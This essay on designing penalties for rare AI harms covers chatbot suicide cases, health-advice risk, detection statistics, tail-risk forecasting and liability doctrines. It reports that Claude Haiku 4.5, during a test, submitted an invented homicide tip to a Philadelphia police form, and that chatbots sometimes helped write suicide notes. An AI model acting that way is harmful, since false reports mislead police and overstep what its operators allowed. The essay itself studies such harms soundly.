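# Designing escalating penalties for rare probabilistic AI harms

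## The problem of rare harms spread over millions of users

A rare probabilistic harm is an injury that a system causes in a very small share of its uses and that nobody can predict from any single use. Medicines and cars cause such harms, and so do the AI systems that hundreds of millions of people now use each week. A chatbot may reply sensibly to nearly everyone and still play a part in a few deaths a year. How much its developer spends on reducing those cases depends partly on what it expects to pay when one comes to light. Economists who study law enforcement treat fines and court awards much like prices, and work out how a firm would respond to different penalty schedules. They developed this theory for crime, pollution and unsafe products, but the AI laws and lawsuits of 2025 and 2026 raise the same questions for chatbots and for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on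 their own.

### What such harms look like

Sophie Rottenberg was 29 and between jobs. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, but not that she had suicidal thoughts. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that she confided those thoughts only to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and kept them from her therapist and best friend. The transcript alone cannot show whether different replies would have saved her. In other cases the family does blame the chatbot. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. Mills Rodrigo's *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (2026) discusses this case alongside several others.

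Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It found leading models far less likely than their predecessors to encourage suicide outright, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026). Most would still help write a farewell note or suicide-related fiction when the user's distress should have been plain, sometimes in the same reply that suggested seeking support. "There are always going to be failures," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios. Developers' safeguards around the models can fail too. In October 2026, testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parental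 alert arrived.

Medical advice is a second source of such harm. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Of the 202,590 conversations, 15,555 were about health. Another AI model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the replies for safety from 1 to 7. Roughly one health conversation in five contained a reply scoring 3 or less, which the researchers treat as high-risk. Typical failures were recommending unsafe doses and not suggesting that the user see a doctor.

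One in five is hardly rare, but it is a rate of risky replies, and the researchers read their scores as measures of risk, not of actual harm. Some users will have ignored the advice, and others will have followed it without harm. The volunteers were not a representative sample. The researchers also gave the judging model what each user had disclosed in earlier conversations, and it then rated about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe as unsafe for that person. Advice to fast carries little risk for a healthy adult but a serious risk for somebody with an ulcer or an eating disorder. The injury depends on the reader as well as the reply, so an inspector who sees only the reply would miss it.

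AI agents may harm people who have never used them. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was in a test that had it make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and then perform them. One page had a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved homicide. Claude submitted an invented tip about seeing someone who matched "the description", though the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions barred logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal details and anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

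The tip ended up as spam and never reached investigators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) makes clear that the police were angrier about the two months Anthropic took to report the incident than about the tip itself. The incident is known largely because it happened in Anthropic's own test, which the company later reviewed. If a customer's agent had sent a false tip under a plausible name, the police might have assumed it came from an unreliable witness.

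### The arithmetic of scale

The best-known figures on how a tiny share becomes a large number concern people in crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October of that year, gave estimates for a typical week. About 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. A further 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* did the multiplication:

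0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people a week

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

Gizmodo also added up all three groups and got nearly three million people. That total overstates the number of individuals because, as OpenAI noted, some users fall into more than one group. Only 0.05% of messages had explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking, but at Gizmodo's figure of 18 billion messages a week, that is nine million a week.

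The user base has since grown to 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News, and 1.2 billion in September, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If the shares had stayed the same, the two groups would now number about 840,000 and 1.8 million people a week. But OpenAI does not appear to have published newer shares, and *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, still used the 0.15% figure in November 2026. OpenAI warned from the start that conversations this rare are hard to detect and that its estimates might change materially as its methods changed.

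All of these figures count people in distress, not harms that ChatGPT caused. Many of those 1.2 million people would have been just as unwell without a chatbot, and some may have been better off for having one to talk to. Estimating the harm would also require the share of such conversations in which the reply is bad, and the chance that a bad reply leads to an injury that would not otherwise have happened. No one has good values for either.

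Invented values at least show the shape of the problem. Suppose that each of the 1.2 million people has one conversation a week that matters, that one reply in a hundred is bad, and that one bad reply in ten thousand leads to an injury. Then:

1,200,000 × 1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1.2 injuries a week

That is about 62 injuries a year, or one for every 13 million weekly users. If a developer ran 50,000 simulated crisis conversations before release, it would see about 500 bad replies at this rate but no injuries, since simulated people cannot be hurt. If the last factor were one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, the yearly total would be below one. Both values are compatible with the public record. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who used chatbots during a mental health crisis, found only a limited number of publicly documented cases and described both the prevalence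 and the causal mechanisms as unclear.

### Why ordinary penalties fall short

Three features of these harms weaken the penalties that work tolerably well for, say, a factory that dumps waste in a river.

- **Rarity per use.** Almost every use of the system is harmless, so neither a test before release nor an inspection afterwards is likely to turn up an injury to penalise.
- **Doubtful attribution.** The same injuries also befall people who never used the system, so a court can seldom be confident that the system caused the one in front of it.
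- **Spread over many victims.** Each family sees only its own loss, so few have the evidence or the money to sue and nobody is well placed to notice a pattern.

Rare harms spread over millions of users have a low proof probability, *p*, which is the chance that somebody notices a harm, traces it to the firm and penalises the firm for it. A firm that plans ahead considers the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by *p*. If one harm in fifty leads to a payment of $5 million, the firm expects to pay $100,000 per harm. The size of a penalty therefore has to take *p* into account.

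### Damages, fines and fault

Legal systems can make a firm pay in several ways, which differ in who receives the money, who brings the case and what that party has to prove.

Damages are money that a court orders one party to pay another for a loss. A fine is money paid to the state for breaking a rule (American statutes often call it a "civil penalty"). The distinction matters for AI because most of the AI statutes of 2025 and 2026 penalize breaches of duties such as disclosure and reporting, not injuries. Under such a statute, a developer could owe a fine when nobody was hurt, or owe nothing after a death if it had filed its reports on time.

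In a private lawsuit, the injured person or the family brings the claim, pays for lawyers unless the lawyers agree to work for a share of the award, and has to prove the case. In American civil courts, that usually means showing that the claim is more likely true than not. A regulator, a public body that enforces a set of rules, does not have to wait for a victim to come forward, and it can often demand documents that no family would ever see. But it has a limited budget and many firms to watch. Governments can also sue, and Axios mentions Florida's own suit against OpenAI alongside those of the families.

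Negligence and strict liability differ in whether carelessness matters. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and a user falls ill. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it took less than reasonable care, for instance by skipping tests that a careful company would have run. Under strict liability, it pays even if it ran every test anyone could think of. Under either rule, the user must prove that the advice caused the illness, rather than the underlying disease or another drug.

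Making a firm pay for an injury is meant to compensate the victim, restoring them as far as money can to where they would have been, and to deter the firm by giving it a reason to prevent the next injury. One payment can do both if every victim sues and wins. But if only one victim in fifty does, an award that fully compensates that person leaves the firm paying a fiftieth of the harm it caused. A large fine might correct the firm's incentive, but the money would go to the treasury and the other 49 victims would still have nothing.

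### Three ways to set the penalty

Per-incident pricing sets a fixed sum for each counted incident, regardless of the firm's care or record. At $50,000 an incident, ten incidents cost $500,000 and a thousand cost $50 million. The rule's drafters have to choose a unit of violation, which is what the law counts as one incident. It could be a message, a conversation, a person, a day or a model version. If one user exchanged forty messages with a chatbot over two days, that could count as forty incidents, two or one.

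Under strict liability for harm, the developer owes whatever loss its system caused, so it owes far more for a death than for a brief illness. A court or a settlement sets the amount after the harm occurs, without a fixed schedule. The victim usually has to bring the claim. The developer owes the same amount regardless of how careful it was or its history.

Recidivism-based escalation ties the penalty to the firm's record of earlier violations. A schedule might start at $50,000 and double each time, so the fifth violation would cost $800,000. Drafters have to decide how long a violation stays on the record and, for AI, whether an old model's violations still count against its developer once a new model has replaced it.

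## Counting rare harms and tracing them to a system

Each of these schedules depends on a count of incidents, a proven loss or a record of past violations, all of which are hard to get when harms are rare and probabilistic. Somebody has to notice the injuries, which takes an enormous sample or a very good detector, and then show that the system caused them. The proof probability, *p*, depends on both steps. If people suspect the chatbot in one death out of five, and can prove its part in a tenth of those, *p* cannot be higher than 2%.

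### What a clean test can rule out

A tester who reads 1,000 conversations and finds no harm has learned less than it might seem. A harm that strikes once in 10,000 conversations would usually not turn up in a sample of that size. The rule of three puts a number on what the tester can rule out. If the true rate of harm is *r*, the chance that *n* independent conversations all turn out clean is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *r* gives, for large *n*:

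r ≈ 3/n

The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any rate above 3/n would have produced at least one harm with more than 95% probability, so statisticians treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound. A thousand clean conversations therefore rule out rates above about 3 in 1,000. To rule out a rate above one in 100 million, the tester needs:

3 × 100,000,000 = 300,000,000 clean conversations

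Reading 300 million conversations at a minute each would take about 2,500 years of full-time work. Yet a harm that occurs once in 100 million conversations can still matter, since a service with two billion conversations a week would cause twenty injuries a week at that rate.

Drug companies have long faced this problem. The medical literature first discussed the rule in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and companies now use it for side effects that never appeared in their trials. Regulators advise them not to calculate a frequency from spontaneous reports, which arrive only when somebody suspects the drug. The rule may give too high a frequency for a side effect that nobody saw in a small trial, but that overestimate might be useful for AI. If a regulator presumed that harm occurred at the upper bound until the developer showed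 otherwise, each additional test without harm would lower the presumed rate, and the developer would have a reason to keep testing.

Whether a study finds no harm also depends on how hard the researchers looked for it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Chatbot testers do badly on follow-up, because a transcript seldom shows what happened to the user afterward.

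In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The team drew half the conversations at random from September 2025 and half from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language model judge read each conversation four times and flagged signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash also has a separate safety classifier, which shows users a banner with crisis resources when it detects a risk. Psychologists read every conversation that the judge flagged but the classifier had passed, and confirmed that the classifier had missed a risk in 80 of them. In 77 of those, the chatbot itself had offered crisis resources. It offered none in the other three, which were all about self-injury without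 suicidal intent.

This procedure could not find cases that both the judge and the classifier had missed, so clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing which ones either system had flagged. Six contained real signs of risk, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/600, or 0.5% of all conversations.

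That result is less reassuring for the people at risk, because the sample contained only six of them. Zero failures in six cases is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. (This is the exact one-sided 95% bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/6); the rule of three is too crude for so small a number.) Stamatis and colleagues warn that a sample of this size may miss rarer failures. Their audit also defined a failure as a missing hotline number and did not follow users to see who came to harm.

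### False alarms

No company can have people read every conversation, so the first pass has to be automatic, and automatic detectors struggle with rare events. In September, Stamatis and colleagues sent psychologists every conversation without a banner that the judge had flagged in at least one of its four readings. By December they required flags in at least three readings, because the lower threshold had produced more false flags than the reviewers could handle.

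The trouble is mostly arithmetic. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose that a detector has 99% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 99 of every 100 true cases, and 99.9% specificity, meaning that it passes 999 of every 1,000 harmless messages. In a million messages:

True cases: 100, of which it flags 99

Harmless messages: 999,900, of which it flags about 1,000

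Share of alarms that are right: 99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

So ten out of eleven alarms from an excellent detector are false. ChatGPT was handling 18 billion messages a week in late 2025. At that volume, the detector would raise about 20 million alarms a week, 18 million of them false. Catching every harmful message would barely change that proportion. For half the alarms to be right, the detector would have to wrongly flag only one harmless message in 10,000.

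OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote the trade-off between precision (the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe conversations that the system flags). "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives," the company writes. It compares the task to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

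Ash's judge seems to do much better, since six of the 11 conversations it flagged in the blind sample were true cases. But one in a hundred conversations in that sample was a true case. If the rate were one in 10,000 and the judge's error rates stayed the same, only about one in 85 alarms would be correct. A detector's precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common true cases were in the sample used to measure it.

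Tying penalties to a count of harms is difficult. If a schedule charged a firm for every flagged conversation, most of the charges would be for harmless ones. If it charged only for confirmed cases, the total would depend on how many reviewers the firm hired and where it set the threshold.

### Forecasting failures that no test has reached

There is at least a partial way around the need for 300 million conversations. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse the same question thousands of times and then give a dangerous answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, choosing the most likely word at every step, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of them. When it answered each question 10,000 times with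 random sampling, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

A question that has never produced a failure may therefore still have a measurable chance of producing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the question's elicitation probability and use it to forecast failures across far more questions than they tested. They measure it for, say, 1,000 test questions, keep the ten highest values, and convert each value *q* to a score, −log(−log *q*). Extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score should fall roughly on a straight line. So they fit a line through the ten points and extend it to estimate the highest elicitation probability to expect among 100,000 questions.

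Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on simulated attempts to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all combinations of test size (100 to 1,000) and deployment size (10,000 to 90,000), the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. The method was more accurate on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although a model's answers to such questions may not match what it actually does.

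They also found that the total risk can be high when no single question is especially risky. If each of 10,000 questions has a one in 10,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, and the test questions always came from the same source as the deployment questions. Real users' prompts can differ from the test questions. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

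Their explanation is that some kinds of input are too rare to appear in the test. Suppose that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request that it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. If the model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common ones can do better. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model to make the forecast accurate. This cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts.

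Angell and colleagues instead reduce the number of repeated answers needed to measure one question's risk, which otherwise runs to thousands. They build an unsafe version of the model by nudging its internal activations towards harmful replies. They sample from that version and weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it, divided by how likely the unsafe version was. If the unsafe version gives a harmful reply one time in ten, and the original is a thousand times less likely to write those same replies, the estimate for the original is one in 10,000. They could estimate probabilities of about that size with 500 samples, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly.

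They also had another model reword each question 25 times without changing its meaning, and the estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about demeaning people for their gender, the estimated risk from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. An estimate for one wording is therefore nearly useless, though pooled estimates over many wordings did predict the risk of unseen ones fairly well. The technique requires access to the model's weights, so an outside investigator could not use it on ChatGPT without OpenAI's help. It has also covered only single questions with single answers, while many of the conversations in the suicide lawsuits ran to thousands of messages.

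Even a perfect forecast of this kind would count bad replies, not injuries.

### Counts without a denominator

Outsiders cannot run these tests on a company's private traffic, so they tend to rely on public incident databases, which collect press reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that raw counts in these databases mix together how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems and how often each use does harm. They propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods and comparing the trends.

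Their worked case concerns American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They count each conversation in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them as a harm. One database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. But the number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because of two broad reports, one of them about OpenAI's own statistics on suicidal users. Another database went from 8 entries to 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, it had one case in 2024 and three in 2025, which they counted as one harm and four harms. The measured increase was therefore fourfold or several thousandfold, depending on the source and on what counted as an incident.

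They then built their own estimates from surveys, web traffic and OpenAI's published figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | about 3 times |
| Conversations with a bad reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | about 1.7 times |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | about 0.56 times |

By these figures, chatbots became much safer per conversation while total harm grew. The researchers' uncertainty calculation gives a weight of 59% to this interpretation and 10% to the interpretation that both exposure and the rate of harm were rising. The rest is unclassifiable.

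The estimated levels are less reliable than the trend. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot and took the share of bad replies from tests on deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI warned that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic, so four million is probably too high. The direction of the trend could still be right if the tests exaggerated the problem by a similar amount in both years.

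A penalty schedule tied to the count of bad replies would have become harsher as each conversation became safer, while one tied only to the rate would have rewarded the industry in a year with 1.6 million more bad replies. It seems sensible to base penalties on total harm, since that is what the public suffers, and to use the rate as evidence of care. This also requires a statistical test to tell real changes in the rate from chance.

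### Whether the system caused the injury

Even if a regulator counts every harmed user correctly, the total will include some who would have come to harm anyway. Courts normally require a claimant to show that, more likely than not, the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter in a manual for American judges, distinguishes general causation, which is whether something can cause a disease at all, from specific causation, which is whether it did so in a particular person. Epidemiologists compare groups of people, so they mostly answer the question of general causation.

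Their figures do provide a starting point for the specific one. The background rate is how often the same injury happens to similar people who do not use the system. Relative risk, *RR*, is the rate among users divided by the background rate. For every *RR* injuries among users, one would have happened anyway and *RR* − 1 are extra. So the chance that the system caused the injury of a randomly chosen victim, the probability of causation, is:

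(RR − 1) / RR

Take an injury that strikes 10 people per million without the system and 13 per million with it:

RR = 13 / 10 = 1.3

(1.3 − 1) / 1.3 ≈ 23%

With 100 million users, there would be 1,300 injuries, 300 more than the 1,000 that would have happened anyway. Each victim could show only a 23% chance that the system was responsible, so all of them would lose their cases and the developer would pay nothing for the 300 injuries it caused.

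A claimant who relies on such figures alone therefore needs a relative risk above 2. A 2001 textbook quoted on the legal blog Schachtman Law makes the link explicit, and Geistfeld's 2006 article, *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability*, points out that a company can escape liability for an unreasonable risk because it does not double the background risk. The question is less settled among British judges. The Supreme Court discussed a "doubles-the-risk" test in *Sienkiewicz v Greif*. *Law and Epidemiological Evidence* (Laleng and Feeny, 2021) reports that lawyers still refer to the test because the judges disagreed and their remarks did not bind later courts.

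The threshold distorts incentives on both sides. With the same 100 million users, a system with a relative risk of 1.99 causes 990 extra injuries and the firm pays nothing. At 2.01, the system is only slightly less safe and causes 1,010 extra injuries, but all 2,010 victims can recover damages, so the firm pays for about twice the harm it caused.

Unlike pills, chatbots leave a transcript, which may help claimants. The 23% is an average over all victims. The figure for a particular user would be well above that if the log showed that the chatbot supplied a method and talked the user out of telling a parent, and lower if the log was full of refusals and referrals. No log can show what the user would have done without a chatbot to talk to.

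The relative risk is hard to measure. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, a study would need roughly 20 million users and 20 million similar non-users to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 13 and 10 per million. Finding similar non-users may be harder than recruiting enough people, because people who confide in a chatbot at night may already be lonelier or more distressed than people who don't, and that difference alone could produce a relative risk of 1.3.

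### Harms that the system prevents

The discussion so far has counted only the injuries the system adds, but it may also prevent some. Stamatis and colleagues cite early pooled evidence that conversational AI can reduce symptoms of depression and distress. Even in one of the three failures they recorded, where Ash gave the user no crisis resources in that conversation, the user wrote afterwards that the urge to cut "went away".

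Suppose the system causes 5 injuries per million users and prevents 2. The rate among users is still 13 (10 − 2 + 5), and a comparison with non-users would still show 3 extra. But the system caused 5 of every 13 injuries, or 38% rather than the formula's 23%. The formula understates the probability that the system caused a given victim's injury because the comparison subtracts the injuries the system prevented from those it caused.

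If the system prevented 6 per million instead, users would have a lower rate than non-users, 9 against 10, and the formula would give a negative number. Five hundred of the 100 million users would still have a genuine complaint. A firm that had to pay all 500, with no credit for the 600 people it had saved, might make the system refuse to discuss suicide. The firm would then owe nothing, but there would be 100 more injuries. For this reason, Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis must subtract the harm avoided. This is hard in practice because families report deaths, but hardly anybody reports a death that was prevented. A regulator could not count the benefit, but it could perhaps estimate it from trials.

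### Paying in proportion to the probability

One response to the 23% problem is to give up the all-or-nothing rule. Under proportional liability, a claimant who proves an *x* percent chance that the defendant caused the injury recovers *x* percent of the damages. Rostron, in *Beyond Market Share Liability*, a 2004 article, notes that legal scholars had been proposing versions of this for decades. If each of the 1,300 injuries is worth $5 million, then:

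1,300 × $5,000,000 × 3/13 = $1.5 billion

300 × $5,000,000 = $1.5 billion

The firm pays exactly for the harm it caused, and its liability no longer jumps at a relative risk of 2. Nobody can tell the 300 victims the system hurt from the 1,000 it didn't, so each receives about $1.15 million, though that looks unfair.

According to Geistfeld, many scholars explain such rules by reasoning that the wrong lies in imposing the risk, and that requiring an injury before anyone can sue keeps the number of cases manageable. If 10,000 people are exposed to a risk and one is injured, there is one claim instead of 10,000.

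Some American courts have accepted proportional awards where a doctor's negligence cost a patient a chance of survival that was already below half. According to Rostron, by 2004 they had not accepted them for large exposed groups in which nobody can say whose illness the exposure caused. Most people whom a chatbot might have harmed are in that position. Proportional awards also require a relative risk, and no court has a reliable one for AI. They would have to apply to every victim, because if those with damning transcripts could still claim full damages while the rest received 23%, the firm would pay too much in total. Like full damages, proportional awards do nothing about victims who never sue.

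### Dividing the bill by market share

Another line of cases began with DES, a synthetic form of estrogen that doctors prescribed to millions of pregnant American women between 1947 and 1971 to prevent miscarriages. Hundreds of companies made it to essentially the same formula. In 1971 a doctor linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters. By then the pills and most pharmacy records were gone. Most daughters could not say which company had made the pills their mothers took, so they lost under the ordinary rule.

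In 1978 Naomi Sheiner, a law student, published a solution that California's Supreme Court adopted two years later in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (Page, 2019, *Write This Down*). Each manufacturer would pay a share of every claimant's damages equal to its share of the market, so a firm with 4% of sales would pay 4%. Over many cases, every firm would then pay for roughly the harm it had caused. New York went further in 1989 and made a manufacturer pay its share even if it could show that the claimant's mother had not taken its pills. Other courts rejected the rule, saying it abandoned proof of causation. A 2005 survey cited by Geistfeld found that at most twenty jurisdictions had decided the question and that nine of them had rejected the doctrine.

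Courts have seldom applied market-share liability to products other than the drug DES, because they insist that the products be "fungible", or interchangeable. Rostron shows that they have used the word for products that serve the same purpose, look alike or carry the same risk. Only equal risk matters when using market share to estimate a firm's share of the injuries. If one firm's pills were twice as dangerous as the others, 5% of the sales would no longer mean 5% of the injuries.

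AI models fail that test. Stamatis and colleagues tested six general-purpose models without the safeguards that companies add to their finished products, and the share of potentially harmful replies ranged from 18% to 52%. When products differ in risk, Rostron proposes adjusting market shares by the available evidence of risk. Suppose that firm A has 60% of the conversations and a failure rate of 10%, and firm B has 40% and a failure rate of 30%. Multiplying each firm's share by its failure rate gives 6% for A and 12% for B, so A would pay one third of the bill and B two thirds.

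The larger problem is that market-share liability helps plaintiffs who cannot identify the defendant, and chatbot victims usually can. The DES daughters could show that DES had injured them but did not know which company had made it. A family with a chat log cannot show that the chatbot caused the death, even though they know whose it was. Rostron accepts that no method of dividing liability will help claimants who are uncertain about more than the defendant's identity.

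Agents are a better fit for this kind of shared liability, because they can hurt people who never used them and so have no log. If an unidentified agent files a false police report, the victim may be able to prove the harm but not know whose agent it was. An open model that runs on many companies' servers is also close to the case of the identical pills. Page makes a similar suggestion about objects that different firms print from one digital blueprint. Firms that feared paying for a share of other firms' accidents would have a reason to keep records and make their products traceable, as Page expects of manufacturers in general. A developer whose agent identified itself would avoid paying that share.

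### Listing injuries and paying from a levy

The United States took a different approach to vaccines in 1986, when Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program after lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had driven several manufacturers out of the business. People who believe a covered vaccine has injured them must file a claim against the federal government before they can sue the manufacturer. The claim does not require proof that anyone was careless. The money comes from a 75-cent tax on each dose for every disease it protects against.

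Under the 1986 Act, the programme uses a table that pairs each vaccine with certain injuries and a time window, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus shot. If a listed injury began within its window, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. People with unlisted injuries can still claim, but they have to prove that the vaccine caused them. The EU's revised product liability rules also let courts presume defect and cause in some lawsuits, but there the producer pays the compensation, not a fund.

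The table works because hardly anything else causes certain vaccine injuries, such as a severe allergic reaction, within hours of an injection. The relative risk within that window is therefore very high. Suicide has many causes and no such window. If the list covered any suicide within a week of using a chatbot, it would include almost every suicide among more than a billion weekly users. The drafters would have to define the trigger by what the transcript contains. For instance, they could require that the system gave a method to someone who had disclosed an intention to die, and that the injury followed within days. That could work, provided the company has to keep the transcript and hand it over.

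In the running example, a levy of $5 million per injury would cost $15 per user per year if it covered only the 300 extra injuries, but $65 if a loose definition put all 1,300 on the list.

A flat levy also gives developers little reason to be careful. A developer that halved its rate of harm would pay the same amount per user as before. This matters less for vaccines, because the Food and Drug Administration licenses each product and monitors it afterwards. Chatbots face no comparable oversight. The levy could instead vary with each developer's record, as employers' premiums for workplace injury insurance often do. That would again require a reliable rate of harm for each firm. But the fund would help to supply one, because families who could claim without hiring an expert or proving fault would have a reason to report injuries that nobody counts now.

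## How large a penalty must be, and what a firm can pay

When a firm pays for only some of the harms it causes, the obvious correction is to charge it more for the ones that are discovered. Economists have a simple formula for how much more, but for rare AI harms it gives penalties so large that American courts may refuse to award them and many firms could not pay them.

### Harm divided by the chance of paying

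*Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) traces the formula to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham in 1789. According to the paper, economists then largely ignored law enforcement until Gary Becker published a famous article on crime and punishment in 1968. Becker treated an offender as someone who compares the gain from an offence with the expected punishment.

Let *g* be the firm's gain from some act, *h* the harm the act does to others, and *s* the penalty if somebody proves it. The firm goes ahead if its gain exceeds the expected penalty:

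g > p × s

For society as a whole, the act is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the harm:

g > h

Both tests allow the same acts when p × s = h, which gives:

s = h / p

Dana (2001), in *Rethinking the Puzzle of Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders*, gives the example of a violation that does $100 of harm and has a 10% chance of detection. The right penalty is $100 / 0.1, or $1,000. If the penalty were only $100, the firm would expect to pay $10 and would commit the violation whenever it expected to gain more than that, even though others would suffer $100 of harm. Dana also notes that the formula does not include the firm's gain, which helps regulators because they seldom know how much a developer saved by skipping a test.

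The model assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, so it treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 like a certain loss of $100. A smaller penalty is enough to deter a firm that dislikes risk. The model also counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society, which is hard to accept when the harm is a death. Polinsky and Shavell note that dropping this assumption would leave their conclusions mostly unchanged but raise the optimal level of sanctions.

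With AI, the "gain" is usually money saved on precautions, and the harm is a matter of chance. Polinsky and Shavell say that the result carries over to accidents. Take the system with 100 million users that causes 300 extra injuries a year, each worth $5 million, and suppose that *p* is 2%. A new safeguard would cost $400 million a year and prevent 100 of the injuries, which is $500 million of harm. The developer compares the cost with what it would save in expected penalties:

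At $5 million per proven injury: 100 × 2% × $5 million = $10 million

At $250 million per proven injury: 100 × 2% × $250 million = $500 million

The developer buys the safeguard only at the higher penalty of $250 million, which is $5 million divided by 2%. If the safeguard cost $600 million, the developer would turn it down even at that penalty, which would be the right decision under the model. It would then pay about six penalties over a year, or $1.5 billion, which is the value of all 300 injuries.

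Becker also suggested that a government can trade the size of a fine against the chance of imposing it. Polinsky and Shavell start with a fine of $4,000 and a 25% chance of detection. A fine of $10,000 with a 10% chance has the same expected value, $1,000, and needs fewer inspectors. Carried to its limit, this reasoning leads to the largest possible fine and very little enforcement. It fits chatbot injuries badly, because *p* is low there mainly for lack of evidence, however much the government spends on inspectors. But the same arithmetic shows that when something limits the penalty, the only way to restore the firm's incentive is to raise *p*.

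### When the regulator gets *p* wrong

Nobody knows *p* for chatbot injuries to within a factor of two, and probably not to within a factor of ten. If a regulator sets the penalty assuming that *p* is 2% when it is 4%, the developer in the example expects to pay $10 million for each $5 million injury, and may withdraw features that do more good than harm. If *p* is 1%, the developer expects to pay half of what it should.

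Such errors matter less when the firm pays only if it was careless. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $700 precaution that would have prevented $1,000 of harm, with a 25% chance of detection. Any fine above $2,800 makes the precaution cheaper than the expected fine, since a quarter of $2,800 is $700. Fines of $4,000 and $40,000 both work, because a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing. But if courts sometimes penalise careful firms by mistake, a huge fine will push firms to spend too much on precautions.

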